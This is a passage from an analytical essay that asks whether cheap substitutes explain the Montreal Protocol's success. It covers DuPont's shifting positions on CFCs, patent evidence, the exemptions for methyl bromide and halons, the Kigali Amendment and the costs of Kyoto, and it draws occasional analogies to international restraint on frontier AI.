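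The officials in 1969 had trouble with a similar boundary. Most wanted to keep only defensive research, but Vannoy argued that the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences, and a Defense Department official found it hard to separate defensive research from offensive research.

A model that could not plan or carry out long tasks would be less hazardous and closer to a true substitute, but it would probably also do less of the work people want. Sandberg similarly argues that limits on behaviour suit some machines, such as industrial robots kept away from people, but rule out many of the most valuable uses of AI, including self-driving cars. A treaty that allows a model as a tool but forbids it as an agent would also require inspectors to keep watching how people use it, whereas for CFCs they can check whether a factory makes them.

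## Whether cheap CFC substitutes existed before the Montreal Protocol

A CFC substitute can help explain the Montreal Protocol only if it was on sale, or close to it, by September 1987. By then, aerosol companies had had cheap substitutes for a decade. Manufacturers of refrigerators and car air conditioners were still waiting for theirs. The chemicals they needed existed in laboratories, but suppliers could not yet produce them in quantity or vouch for their safety.

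### Aerosols in the 1970s

By Sunstein's account, American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the 1974 warning about ozone, before their government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other big companies followed. Congress passed a law in 1977 that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate threats to the ozone layer, and the agency banned CFCs from non-essential aerosols the next year. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries imposed similar bans.

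The aerosol bans cost almost nothing because pump sprays and roll-ons already existed, but they did little to prepare companies to replace CFCs in uses where substitution was harder. Dugoua finds hardly any patents or scientific articles from those years on the chemicals that later replaced CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents.

The American producers did lose money when the aerosol market disappeared. Their factories could make more CFCs than they could sell, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that DuPont and the other American companies lost about 20 per cent of the world market, while European rivals went on selling CFCs for aerosols. By the mid-1980s DuPont was earning little from the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, so it had less to lose from new limits than its large market share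 suggested.

### Known molecules that nobody could sell

Chemists knew roughly where to look for the other replacements. A good candidate had to be similar enough to a CFC to behave like one in existing equipment, but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Inventors had patented some HCFCs and HFCs in the 1930s. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production and was the refrigerant in many home air conditioners, although according to Dugoua its toxicity kept it out of many other uses.

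After identifying a possible substitute, companies still had to find an affordable way to make it by the tonne, test it on animals for years, and adapt compressors and lubricants to work with it. Several producers began this research in the late 1970s and gave it up around 1981, when they expected the replacements to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. DuPont's scientists had identified candidates but found them all too toxic or too expensive.

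Politics had also removed the reason to persist with substitutes. Industry had blocked a 1980 EPA proposal to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, likewise judges that before the treaty no replacement was readily apparent and any replacement was likely to be expensive.

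But a substitute can be too expensive to compete with CFCs and still be cheap enough for a government to require. Refrigerant makes up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If the share were 1 per cent, a refrigerant at five times the price would add 4 per cent to the cost of the appliance. No manufacturer would accept that cost while its competitors used CFCs, but if all of them had to switch, customers would barely notice. Whether people call the substitutes expensive or cheap often depends on whether they are thinking of the price per kilogram or the effect on the cost of the final product.

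### DuPont's changes of position

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It then spent a decade arguing that no such research existed. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue, and in June 1986 two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran atmospheric models using DuPont's new forecast of faster growth in CFC use. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario. Steed and McFarland concluded that production should not rise above its current level, and senior managers agreed. In September the industry's lobby group endorsed international limits, and DuPont followed.

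DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this was part of their appeal to the company. CFCs had become a bulk commodity with thin margins, whereas the new chemicals would be hard to make, so few companies could compete and profits would be higher. Customers would not buy them while CFCs remained plentiful, so DuPont needed governments to restrict the supply of CFCs. Contrary to the popular story, cheap replacements would have given DuPont less to gain from a treaty, because customers might have switched without one.

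DuPont also feared that the US government would impose stricter rules at home, which its European competitors would escape. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. They wanted to end CFC production within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont supported the treaty in 1987 but still maintained that the science justified a limit on production, not an immediate cut.

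In March 1988, a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its executives said they had simply followed the evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect decided in 1986, and Sunstein regards the reasons for the 1986 shift as unclear. Neither account suggests that DuPont had a finished replacement refrigerant.

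In 1988, company officials still thought alternatives for the main refrigeration uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont was relying heavily on HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine but still had to pass toxicity tests. Steed said that "there aren't any guarantees". A promising replacement for a CFC solvent had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. American factories had made 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers the year before, all of which used CFCs.

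DuPont then moved faster than it had forecast. Its researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and ACHR News, a cooling industry trade publication, dates the company's first commercial blends to 1991.

### Why the first target was a 50 per cent cut

The Montreal target suited what was known about substitutes. Companies could recycle CFCs, use less of them, and replace the CFC aerosols still on sale in Europe. They could also switch to HCFC-22 in some foam packaging, a use American regulators approved in 1988. Dugoua likens the problem to a cost curve that stays low and flat over a large range of cuts, then becomes steep and uncertain. Industry lobbied against a complete ban, and negotiators failed to agree on one. The expected cost was low partly because the agreed cuts stopped before the steep part of the curve.

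### Counting patents and articles

If companies had already developed the replacements by 1987, they should have had little left to invent. Dugoua tested this in the 2025 *Review of Economics and Statistics* study introduced earlier. She listed 14 molecules, 12 from a December 1988 report on how possible CFC substitutes would affect health and the atmosphere and two from histories of the negotiations. She searched for all their known names in 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles.

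Mentions of the 14 molecules were rare and roughly steady before 1987, then rose steeply. Chemical research in general might have been growing, so Dugoua compared these CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial substances such as benzene and formaldehyde that have many uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose mentions had followed the most similar trend to the substitutes' before the treaty.

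Her first method subtracts the change in the pollutants' counts after 1987 from the change in the substitutes' counts. Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. Between 1988 and 1992, that annual count rose by about 21 more than the comparison group's, an increase of almost 400 per cent. Articles rose by more than 500 per cent in the years to 1995. The difference becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

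These figures probably overstate the growth in research, because about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one of the molecules and are counted more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single group and compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of pollutants that matched the group's record up to 1985. The resulting estimates are lower but more reliable, with increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles, so research still more than doubled.

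Monthly counts of patent applications for CFC substitutes climbed gradually after September 1987, which is evidence against European producers' suspicion at the time that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Dugoua reasons that companies with finished inventions would have hurried to patent them once the treaty made them valuable, because several competitors were working on the same few molecules. Applications would then have surged within months. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain, since a producer had to test a new solvent or refrigerant with the customers who would use it.

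DuPont and its American competitor Allied are a partial exception. Within weeks of the Montreal meeting, both applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on certain technologies, but most of their patents date from 1989 or later. Of the 566 companies and other organisations that took out patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43 per cent of the patents.

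The study is strong evidence against the idea that the replacements had already been developed. It is weaker evidence that the 1987 text alone caused the research. The rise became clear only after the scientific findings of March 1988 and DuPont's decision to leave the CFC business, and the period also includes the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, which Dugoua intends her estimate to cover. To test whether consumer alarm could explain the result, she looked at molecules with purely industrial uses and found a similar rise. But the new science might have led companies to expect stricter domestic laws even without a treaty. Patents also measure effort, and are a poor guide to how expensive the finished products were.

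### What forecasters expected and what CFC users paid

Prices are more direct evidence of cost. When a government limits the supply of CFCs, their price rises until it roughly equals what users would have to spend to do without one more kilogram. The price therefore indicates the marginal cost of the limit. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used American CFC prices as this measure to check two sets of forecasts.

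The cost forecasts published in May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were used mostly in foam and cooling. They were modestly too low for CFC-113, the solvent that electronics companies used to clean circuit boards. The forecasts published in August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have underestimated the cost of the main CFC limits. Whether the treaty turned out cheaper than expected therefore depends on which forecasts are used for comparison.

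Errors of this kind are common. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost for 12 rules and underestimated it for 6.

### The case that restraint was cheap anyway

A government could have considered the treaty a bargain even if it expected the substitutes to be expensive. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates of what the 1987 terms would mean for the United States, as Barrett tabulated them, in billions of 1985 dollars:

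| | Other countries also join | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

In the two-state example, this is the case where c is far below b and a state gains by restraining itself alone. The United States would still have gained from acting alone if the cost had been 60 times higher. The treaty was worth having because action by other countries would add $2.2 trillion in American benefits at no extra American cost.

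Almost all the benefits come from preventing skin cancer deaths, and they depend on long projections. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) assumed that without new rules CFC use would grow until 2050, and that at least half the ozone would be gone by the end of the twenty-first century. The agency put a money value on each death avoided among Americans, including people not yet born. The analysis came out in August 1988, the same month as the forecasts that Hammitt found too low, so the $21 billion may also be too low. Neither problem is likely to reverse the result, because the ratio is so large.

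Officials had similar figures before they went to Montreal. In May 1987, Thomas Moore of the President's Council of Economic Advisers sent the White House a draft paragraph on costs and benefits. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) put the cost of a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut at no more than $13 billion and the benefits at about 100 times the cost. A further cut of 30 per cent also looked worthwhile, though by a much smaller margin. Moore added that the cost could be much lower "if substitutes for CFCs are cheaper than presently anticipated", so his case for the treaty did not depend on cheap substitutes.

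Estimates with a wider scope are less favorable. Sunstein's rough global figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, put the cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060 and the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 5 to 1. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* predicted that phasing out CFCs completely would cost US users of refrigeration and air conditioning between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over ten years. The institute campaigns against regulation and had reason to choose pessimistic assumptions. Its estimate also covers giving up CFCs entirely, whereas the EPA's $21 billion is for cutting them by half.

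If the benefits were so large, countries might have reduced their emissions without any agreement. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. They reasoned that if each government was acting only in its own interest, given what others did, richer countries should have cut more, because they can afford more protection. The size of the cuts was closely related to national income, and they concluded that the reductions were consistent with uncooperative behaviour.

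The finding depends on disputed data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, pointed out that most of the emission figures were estimates rather than government reports. These estimates overstated the cuts and seem to have created a false link with income. When he used the figures that countries had reported to the UN, the relationship no longer held. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the older figures were the right ones to use because policymakers had them at the time. That is a reasonable defence of a model of what governments believed, but it does not establish that the cuts took place. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

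Even the original result would not show that countries would have made the same cuts without a treaty. Governments were negotiating throughout the period, and some may have acted early because they expected binding limits.

### Whether cost-benefit analysis decided American policy

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes that the figures drove American policy at all. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he credits a coalition of officials and scientists at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere, who prevailed despite long resistance from the White House. He also points to American producers' wish to have their European competitors bound by the same rules, and to the rise of the German Greens. In a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw similarly suggests that governments may act on considerations other than costs and benefits.

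Grundmann is right that the outcome depended on more than weighing costs and benefits. Dugoua mentions that President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration to approve the agreement. But officials also discussed costs and benefits at the time. Five days after Moore's memorandum, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) gave the objective as "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs". Grundmann relies on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, and Sunstein quotes the same book for the view that the economic advisers' study was a "major break" in the internal dispute. The two accounts are compatible if the coalition wanted strict controls for its own reasons and used the study to win over sceptics.

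Grundmann also does not dispute that the cost was low. He agrees that substitutes became available quickly once governments had acted, and that industry had exaggerated the difficulty.

### Trade measures and payments

Another explanation emphasizes the penalties for staying out more than the cost of restraint. The protocol's members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban imports of their products made with CFCs, so a country that relied on exports could gain by joining even if it disliked the limits. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes much of the treaty's success to such credible sanctions. The OECD singles out the trade restrictions and the financing mechanism as new to environmental law. Payments from the fund mattered most to poorer countries, which had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, partly because skin cancer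 mainly threatens people with light skin. Both measures help explain why nearly every country eventually joined, and the trade rules also assured companies that competitors outside the treaty would not undercut them. The two measures explain less about the original bargain, because the fund dates from 1990 and the threat of sanctions cannot account for why the United States wanted a treaty.

### Premises 1 and 2

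Premise 1, that cheap substitutes made it cheap to give up CFCs, is true of aerosols. In refrigeration, HFC-134a was not ready in 1987, and its safety and price were still uncertain. In other uses, measures such as recycling made many of the first cuts affordable. The premise would be more accurate if it said that governments expected a 50 per cent cut to be cheap and had some reason to hope that the remaining cuts would become cheap too.

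The evidence for premise 2, that cheap restraint produced the agreement, is mixed. The low expected cost made it easier for American officials to support the treaty. But if national cost had been decisive, Europe should have been keener than the United States, because its companies could still make the nearly free switch away from CFC aerosols. Britain, France and Italy instead led the opposition. Sunstein attributes the British position largely to the interests of Imperial Chemical Industries, a major CFC producer and exporter, which became more favourable to controls after 1987 as it saw a market for replacements. Producers' expected profits and national cost both help explain the positions of the British and American governments.

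Another problem with Premise 2 is that the cost wasn't settled before governments acted. Companies did much of the work that lowered it because they expected limits on CFCs. DuPont publicly supported such limits about five years before it had an HFC refrigerant to sell.

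## Ozone-depleting uses that had no good substitute

The Montreal Protocol covered both CFCs and chemicals that were much harder to replace, with the same governments, expert panels and trade rules. Comparing these chemicals is therefore a closer test of the substitute theory than comparing ozone with climate. If good substitutes explain the treaty's success, restraint should have broken down where they were missing.

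### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds, fungi and roundworms. Farmers inject it about two feet into the soil before planting and cover the ground with plastic, but 50 to 95 per cent still reaches the atmosphere, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. The protocol's members first controlled it in 1992, and industrial countries later agreed to stop making and importing it by January 2005, apart from exempted uses. No single replacement worked against so many pests in so many places. Steam, for example, suited only certain pests and types of soil.

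The main exemption was for "critical" uses. Under the criteria in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a government could nominate a use if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and users had no alternative that was technically and economically feasible, acceptable for health and the environment, and suited to their crops. This standard was looser than the one for essential uses of other chemicals, where market disruption alone was not enough.

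American farmers applied to the EPA, and the government decided what to nominate. An expert committee reviewed the nominations before the treaty's members settled the amounts. Each round took up to three years and covered a single year's use, so farmers had to make a new case for each year.

The EPA published the American amounts as percentages of the country's consumption in 1991, which was 25,528 tonnes. The table converts them to tonnes, rounds them, and adds the stocks that remained in the United States from before 2005.

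| Year | Requested by the US | Authorised by members | US stocks at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 12,994 |
| 2006 | 8,900 | 8,200 | 9,974 |
| 2007 | 7,400 | 6,600 | 7,941 |
| 2008 | 5,900 | 5,400 | 6,458 |
| 2009 | 5,000 | 4,300 | 4,271 |
| 2010 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,064 |
| 2011 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,803 |
| 2012 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,249 |
| 2013 | 640 | 560 | 627 |

Over these nine years, members authorised about 91 per cent of what the United States requested, but the requests fell by 94 per cent. For 2015 the government requested exemptions only for strawberries, fresh dates and dry-cured ham. In 2016, eleven years after the deadline, exemptions still covered strawberry growers in California and producers of cured pork.

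Other countries used the exemption too, mostly on a smaller scale. In November 2004, members permitted 13 countries to produce or import a total of about 11,700 tonnes for 2006. The United States received 59 per cent of this, according to figures in *Critical use exemptions* (2004) by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists permission for the Netherlands to use 120 kilograms and for Australia to use about five tonnes on packaged rice.

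Critics in the United States focused on the stockpile, which in each of the first four years was larger than the total amount that members authorised. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that it had allowed more new production than users needed. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2006 because American courts could not enforce the members' decisions on exemptions.

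Growers argued that an alternative could work in a trial and still fail them in practice. California limited how much of a leading alternative fumigant, 1,3-dichloropropene, strawberry growers could use in each district. Another alternative, methyl iodide, met fierce opposition because it was so toxic, and its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 2012, little more than a year after California had approved it. The EPA came to believe that alternatives could manage the pests in most cases. The two positions are compatible because the criteria also covered whether an alternative was affordable and suited a particular crop, and much of the argument was therefore about cost.

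A separate exemption covers fumigation to stop pests crossing borders, for example in logs, and has no end date.

### Halons and inhalers

Some uses of halons, the fire-fighting chemicals, had no proven substitute either. Yet industrial countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production. Andersen and colleagues explain that testing equipment and training people to use it had accounted for 90 per cent of halon emissions, and that experts from the US Air Force and the fire-protection industry showed how to do without both. Electronics experts also found that water sprinklers could safely protect most equipment, and that companies could protect their data by keeping copies elsewhere.

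The remaining halon users could draw on old stocks, because halon stays in its cylinder until there is a fire, and owners can recover it from equipment they no longer need and pass it on. Methyl bromide mostly escapes when farmers use it, which helps explain why they kept asking for new production. How long existing supplies last may therefore matter as much as the quality of the substitute.

The stocks have postponed the problem in aviation but not solved it. Civil aircraft still rely on halon 1301, and in 2024 the members adopted a decision on keeping enough recycled halon available for future needs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The long-term supply is uncertain, and the treaty's technical panel is due to report on alternatives in 2027. The trade publication Refindustry (2026) reports that delegates have discussed letting civil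 aviation use halon 1301 for up to 50 more years.

Asthma inhalers that used CFCs to propel the medicine qualified for the stricter essential-use exemption. A new propellant had to deliver the right dose and be safe to breathe, so testing took years. American regulators approved the first CFC-free inhaler in 1996, the year of the CFC deadline for industrial countries. The last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013. The new propellants were HFCs, which manufacturers would later have to replace as well.

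### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Many HFCs warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals moved to HFCs. In the other cases, users found different methods, contained the chemicals or gave up non-essential products. Even so, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, partly because more people were buying air conditioners.

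In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs. Without the amendment, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says, annual emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050. The schedule depends on the country:

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
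| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| A later group, including India, Pakistan and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

Some countries with very hot climates can delay their first limits by four years, because replacements that cool well in extreme heat are harder to find. The International Institute of Refrigeration's review *Looking back on 2025* reports that none had made full use of this option by the end of 2025.

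No country has to give up HFCs completely. Each government can decide which uses to spare within the 15 or 20 per cent that remains, whereas farmers who wanted methyl bromide had to justify its use on every crop to an international committee. Inhalers are still difficult to convert because of strict safety standards, and some fire-suppression systems, including those in aircraft, have no fully viable alternative.

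Chemical producers had a commercial reason to support the Kigali Amendment, much as DuPont had in the 1980s. They had developed newer refrigerants that cause little warming, and limits on HFCs would create a market for them. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the successor to the lobby group that endorsed CFC limits in 1986, backed the agreement. Unlike with CFCs in 1987, however, substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs when members agreed to limit them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Kigali therefore fits the popular account of ozone diplomacy better than the original Montreal agreement.

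By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. Almost all of those with targets have met their first ones, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. But scientists measure more HFC-23, an especially powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain.

The Multilateral Fund's budget is also shrinking. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was almost $1 billion. The technical panel had estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, but Australia and the United States argued that the last budget had far exceeded what developing countries required.

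### The American delay of 2026

Congress passed a law in 2020 to cut the supply of HFCs, and the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022. In May 2026, however, the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six years beyond the original 2026 and 2027 deadlines to stop buying new HFC equipment. The agency expects the change to save $976 million by 2050, but Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* that the agency's analysis fully counted only the lower purchase price of older equipment.

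American manufacturers were among those who objected. Hillphoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration systems for supermarkets, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the original deadlines. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, said the EPA was "rewarding the companies that did not invest". Eighteen states have challenged the rule (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2026). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is also suing, but argues that the EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

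The delay is only a partial retreat, because the 2020 law still requires the total supply of HFCs to fall. Opponents warn that prices will rise if shops keep buying equipment that needs a shrinking supply of refrigerant, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla (2026). The case also shows that a good substitute does not guarantee steady restraint, since the government gave buyers longer to choose the cheaper equipment even though carbon dioxide systems were on sale.

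### Exceptions in place of collapse

Poor substitutes delayed the end of particular ozone-depleting uses, by more than a decade for methyl bromide and inhalers and by more than three decades for halons in aircraft. The protocol's members wrote exceptions to allow these uses in the meantime. Cooperation continued despite the delays. No country has left the protocol, and its members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

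The two-state example shows how an exemption can make an agreement worthwhile for both states. With b at 3 and c at 7, a complete joint ban leaves each state worse off by 1. Suppose the last tenth of the chemical's use causes a tenth of the harm but accounts for half the cost of the ban. If both states exempt that use, b falls to 2.7 and c to 3.5, so each gains 1.9 from joint restraint. They still need the treaty, because c exceeds b and neither would restrain itself alone.

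Exempting uses that have no good substitute works only if those uses are small and harm rises in proportion to use. Both were roughly true of ozone. By 2013 the American exemption for methyl bromide was 2.2 per cent of the baseline, and a few hundred tonnes could do only limited damage. Exempting one frontier AI project could defeat the purpose of a restraint if that project alone could cause a catastrophe.

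The American record on methyl bromide may also make the substitutes look worse than they were. Strawberry growers were a concentrated group with a lot to lose, while the benefit of a faster phase-out was spread thinly across the world. The growers' political influence partly explains the exemptions, and the large stockpile suggests that the United States could have managed with less new production.

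Methyl bromide also differed from CFCs in ways unrelated to substitutes. It lasts less than a year in the atmosphere and has natural as well as human sources, so a delay in phasing it out did less lasting harm than a similar delay with CFCs would have done.

When members first limited methyl bromide in 1992, the protocol already had a fund, expert panels and trade restrictions, and a government that left the protocol over one pesticide would have put its trade in other controlled chemicals at risk. The hard cases are therefore good evidence that an established treaty can survive poor substitutes, but much weaker evidence that governments could have created the treaty if refrigeration and aerosols had been as hard to change as strawberry farming.

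## Whether the cost of abatement is what held back the Kyoto Protocol

Governments could exempt the ozone-depleting uses that had no good substitute because those uses were small. Governments that wanted to cut carbon dioxide could not exempt fossil fuels in the same way, because coal, oil and gas supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in the 1990s. People burned them to drive cars, heat homes, make steel and generate electricity. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements too, but thousands of companies and many governments produced fossil fuels, and most had little else to sell.

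Fossil-fuel equipment also lasts a long time. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, who advised President Clinton during the negotiations, writes in *You're Getting Warmer* (2002) that a power station has a natural life of at least forty years. A country that wanted deep cuts within two decades would have to close coal-fired stations early and pay for new ones. If it announced the same cuts three or four decades ahead, companies could change fuels as their old plants wore out. The Kyoto Protocol's first targets were for 2008 to 2012. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), Barrett reports one estimate that a gradual transition could have made the last ton cut in 2010 at least ten times cheaper.

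Negotiators chose the early deadline for political reasons. According to Frankel, nobody in Washington would have believed a president who promised cuts thirty years in the future. He personally favoured a commitment that emissions would stop rising between 2010 and 2020. By his account, this would have done almost as much for the climate as returning to 1990 levels by 2010, with about an eighth of the effect on energy prices. Environmentalists thought it too weak, and he was sure the Europeans would have rejected it. Some of Kyoto's expected cost therefore came from the timetable rather than from a lack of substitutes.

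### What economists expected the treaty to cost

Estimates of the cost to the United States depended heavily on emissions trading, which lets a country meet its target by paying for cuts elsewhere. Barrett reports forecasts that, without trading, the last ton of carbon cut in 2010 would cost rich countries $125 or $240. In China, which had no target, the corresponding cost was zero, so cutting a ton there instead would save at least $100.

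The Clinton administration's analysis, *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (July 1998), put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, or about 0.1 per cent of national output. *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, instead estimates the total present value of the costs, and Sunstein uses its figures. The table shows how both estimates of American costs change with the amount of trading. The administration published only percentage savings for the first two cases, so the dollar figures here are calculated from those percentages.

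| Who trades | Clinton administration, per year | Nordhaus and Boyer, total in 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| No international trading | About $60 billion | $852 billion |
| Industrial countries | About $26 billion | $325 billion |
| Developing countries too | $12 billion | $91 billion |

The scenario in the last row differs slightly between the two columns, because the administration included only "key" developing countries, while Nordhaus and Boyer assumed worldwide trading. The administration got its lower figure, $7 billion, by assuming that the European Union would stay out of the market, leaving more cheap permits for American buyers.

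Both of the administration's headline figures assumed that those developing countries would accept limits equal to their expected emissions and sell permits if they emitted less. Kyoto contained no such limits, so the official estimate of $7 billion to $12 billion was for the treaty Clinton hoped to get rather than the one his negotiators had agreed to. Kyoto did let companies earn credits for projects in poorer countries. With those credits, the cost would have been about $20 billion a year, using the administration's percentages.

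Other forecasters were much gloomier. The administration expected electricity prices to rise by 3 to 5 per cent, but Sunstein cites a study by its own Department of Energy that projected increases of 20 to 86 per cent. An industry-funded study by the forecasting firm WEFA predicted the loss of 2.4 million jobs and $300 billion in output, figures that Sunstein considers "wildly inflated". According to a government summary, *The Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change*, most studies that found enormous losses had ignored emissions trading.

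But trading made the treaty cheaper partly by allowing higher emissions. Russia's economy had collapsed, so its emissions were far below its target, and it could sell the unused allowance without cutting anything. Barrett considers a case in which only the United States and Russia trade, using emissions projected for 2000. Together, the two countries emit about 406 million tonnes more carbon dioxide with trading than they would if each kept to its own limit.

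### What the United States stood to gain

Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would bring the United States $12 billion in benefits, against $325 billion in costs with emissions trading among industrial countries. Sunstein assumes that if the United States met its target alone, it would bear the same cost for roughly no benefit. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's expected benefits to the United States were about 170 times its cost.

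The American position on Kyoto resembles the two-state example where c is 7, in which a state is worse off even if both states show restraint. Cheaper abatement would not easily have changed this. For the United States to break even, its cost would have had to fall by 96 per cent from $325 billion. With worldwide trading, the cost would still have been more than seven times the benefit.

The benefit was small largely because the treaty would do so little to limit warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. Clinton's advisers thought it would lower the temperature in 2050 by about a tenth of a degree if only the countries with Kyoto targets took part. The targets were modest, past emissions would continue to warm the planet, and China and India were free to increase their emissions.

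The benefit also depends on how economists value climate damage. Nordhaus and Boyer put the present cost of climate change to the world at about $4 trillion, but a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to future harm, would raise that figure. Frankel says uncertainty over the discount rate alone could justify anything from large immediate cuts to no cuts at first. The Clinton administration did not estimate the treaty's benefits in dollars. It cited one economist's estimate that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cost the United States $89 billion a year, but Kyoto would have prevented only a small part of that damage.

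Economists even disagreed about whether the treaty was worthwhile for the world. In 1998, Barrett thought its benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts wherever they were cheapest, because most estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon were close to the administration's estimate of the cost of avoiding it. That year, in *Requiem for Kyoto*, Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty's benefits would be only one-seventh of its costs, and that a better-designed policy could achieve the same cooling for about an eighth of the cost.

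### Sunstein's explanation and two replies

Sunstein infers that the United States refused to join because it expected to pay far more than it would gain. He argues that many other countries accepted targets because they could meet them with little effort. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 8 per cent when reunification had already reduced them by 10 per cent, and Britain was more than halfway to its own target. Russia could expect to make money by selling permits. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of a bad bargain, not that they consulted these tables.

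In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw, who worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001, rejects the idea that the cost of abatement held back Kyoto. He considers cost-benefit figures for the protocol too speculative to mean anything, because nobody can predict a climate catastrophe or put a price on many of the effects. He also says no commonly accepted analysis played a strong part in setting policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation and environmental treaties, bitter partisanship, and the Bush administration's dislike of international law and ties to the oil industry. President Bush reportedly said "It wouldn't be cool" when one of Magraw's staff asked him in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto.

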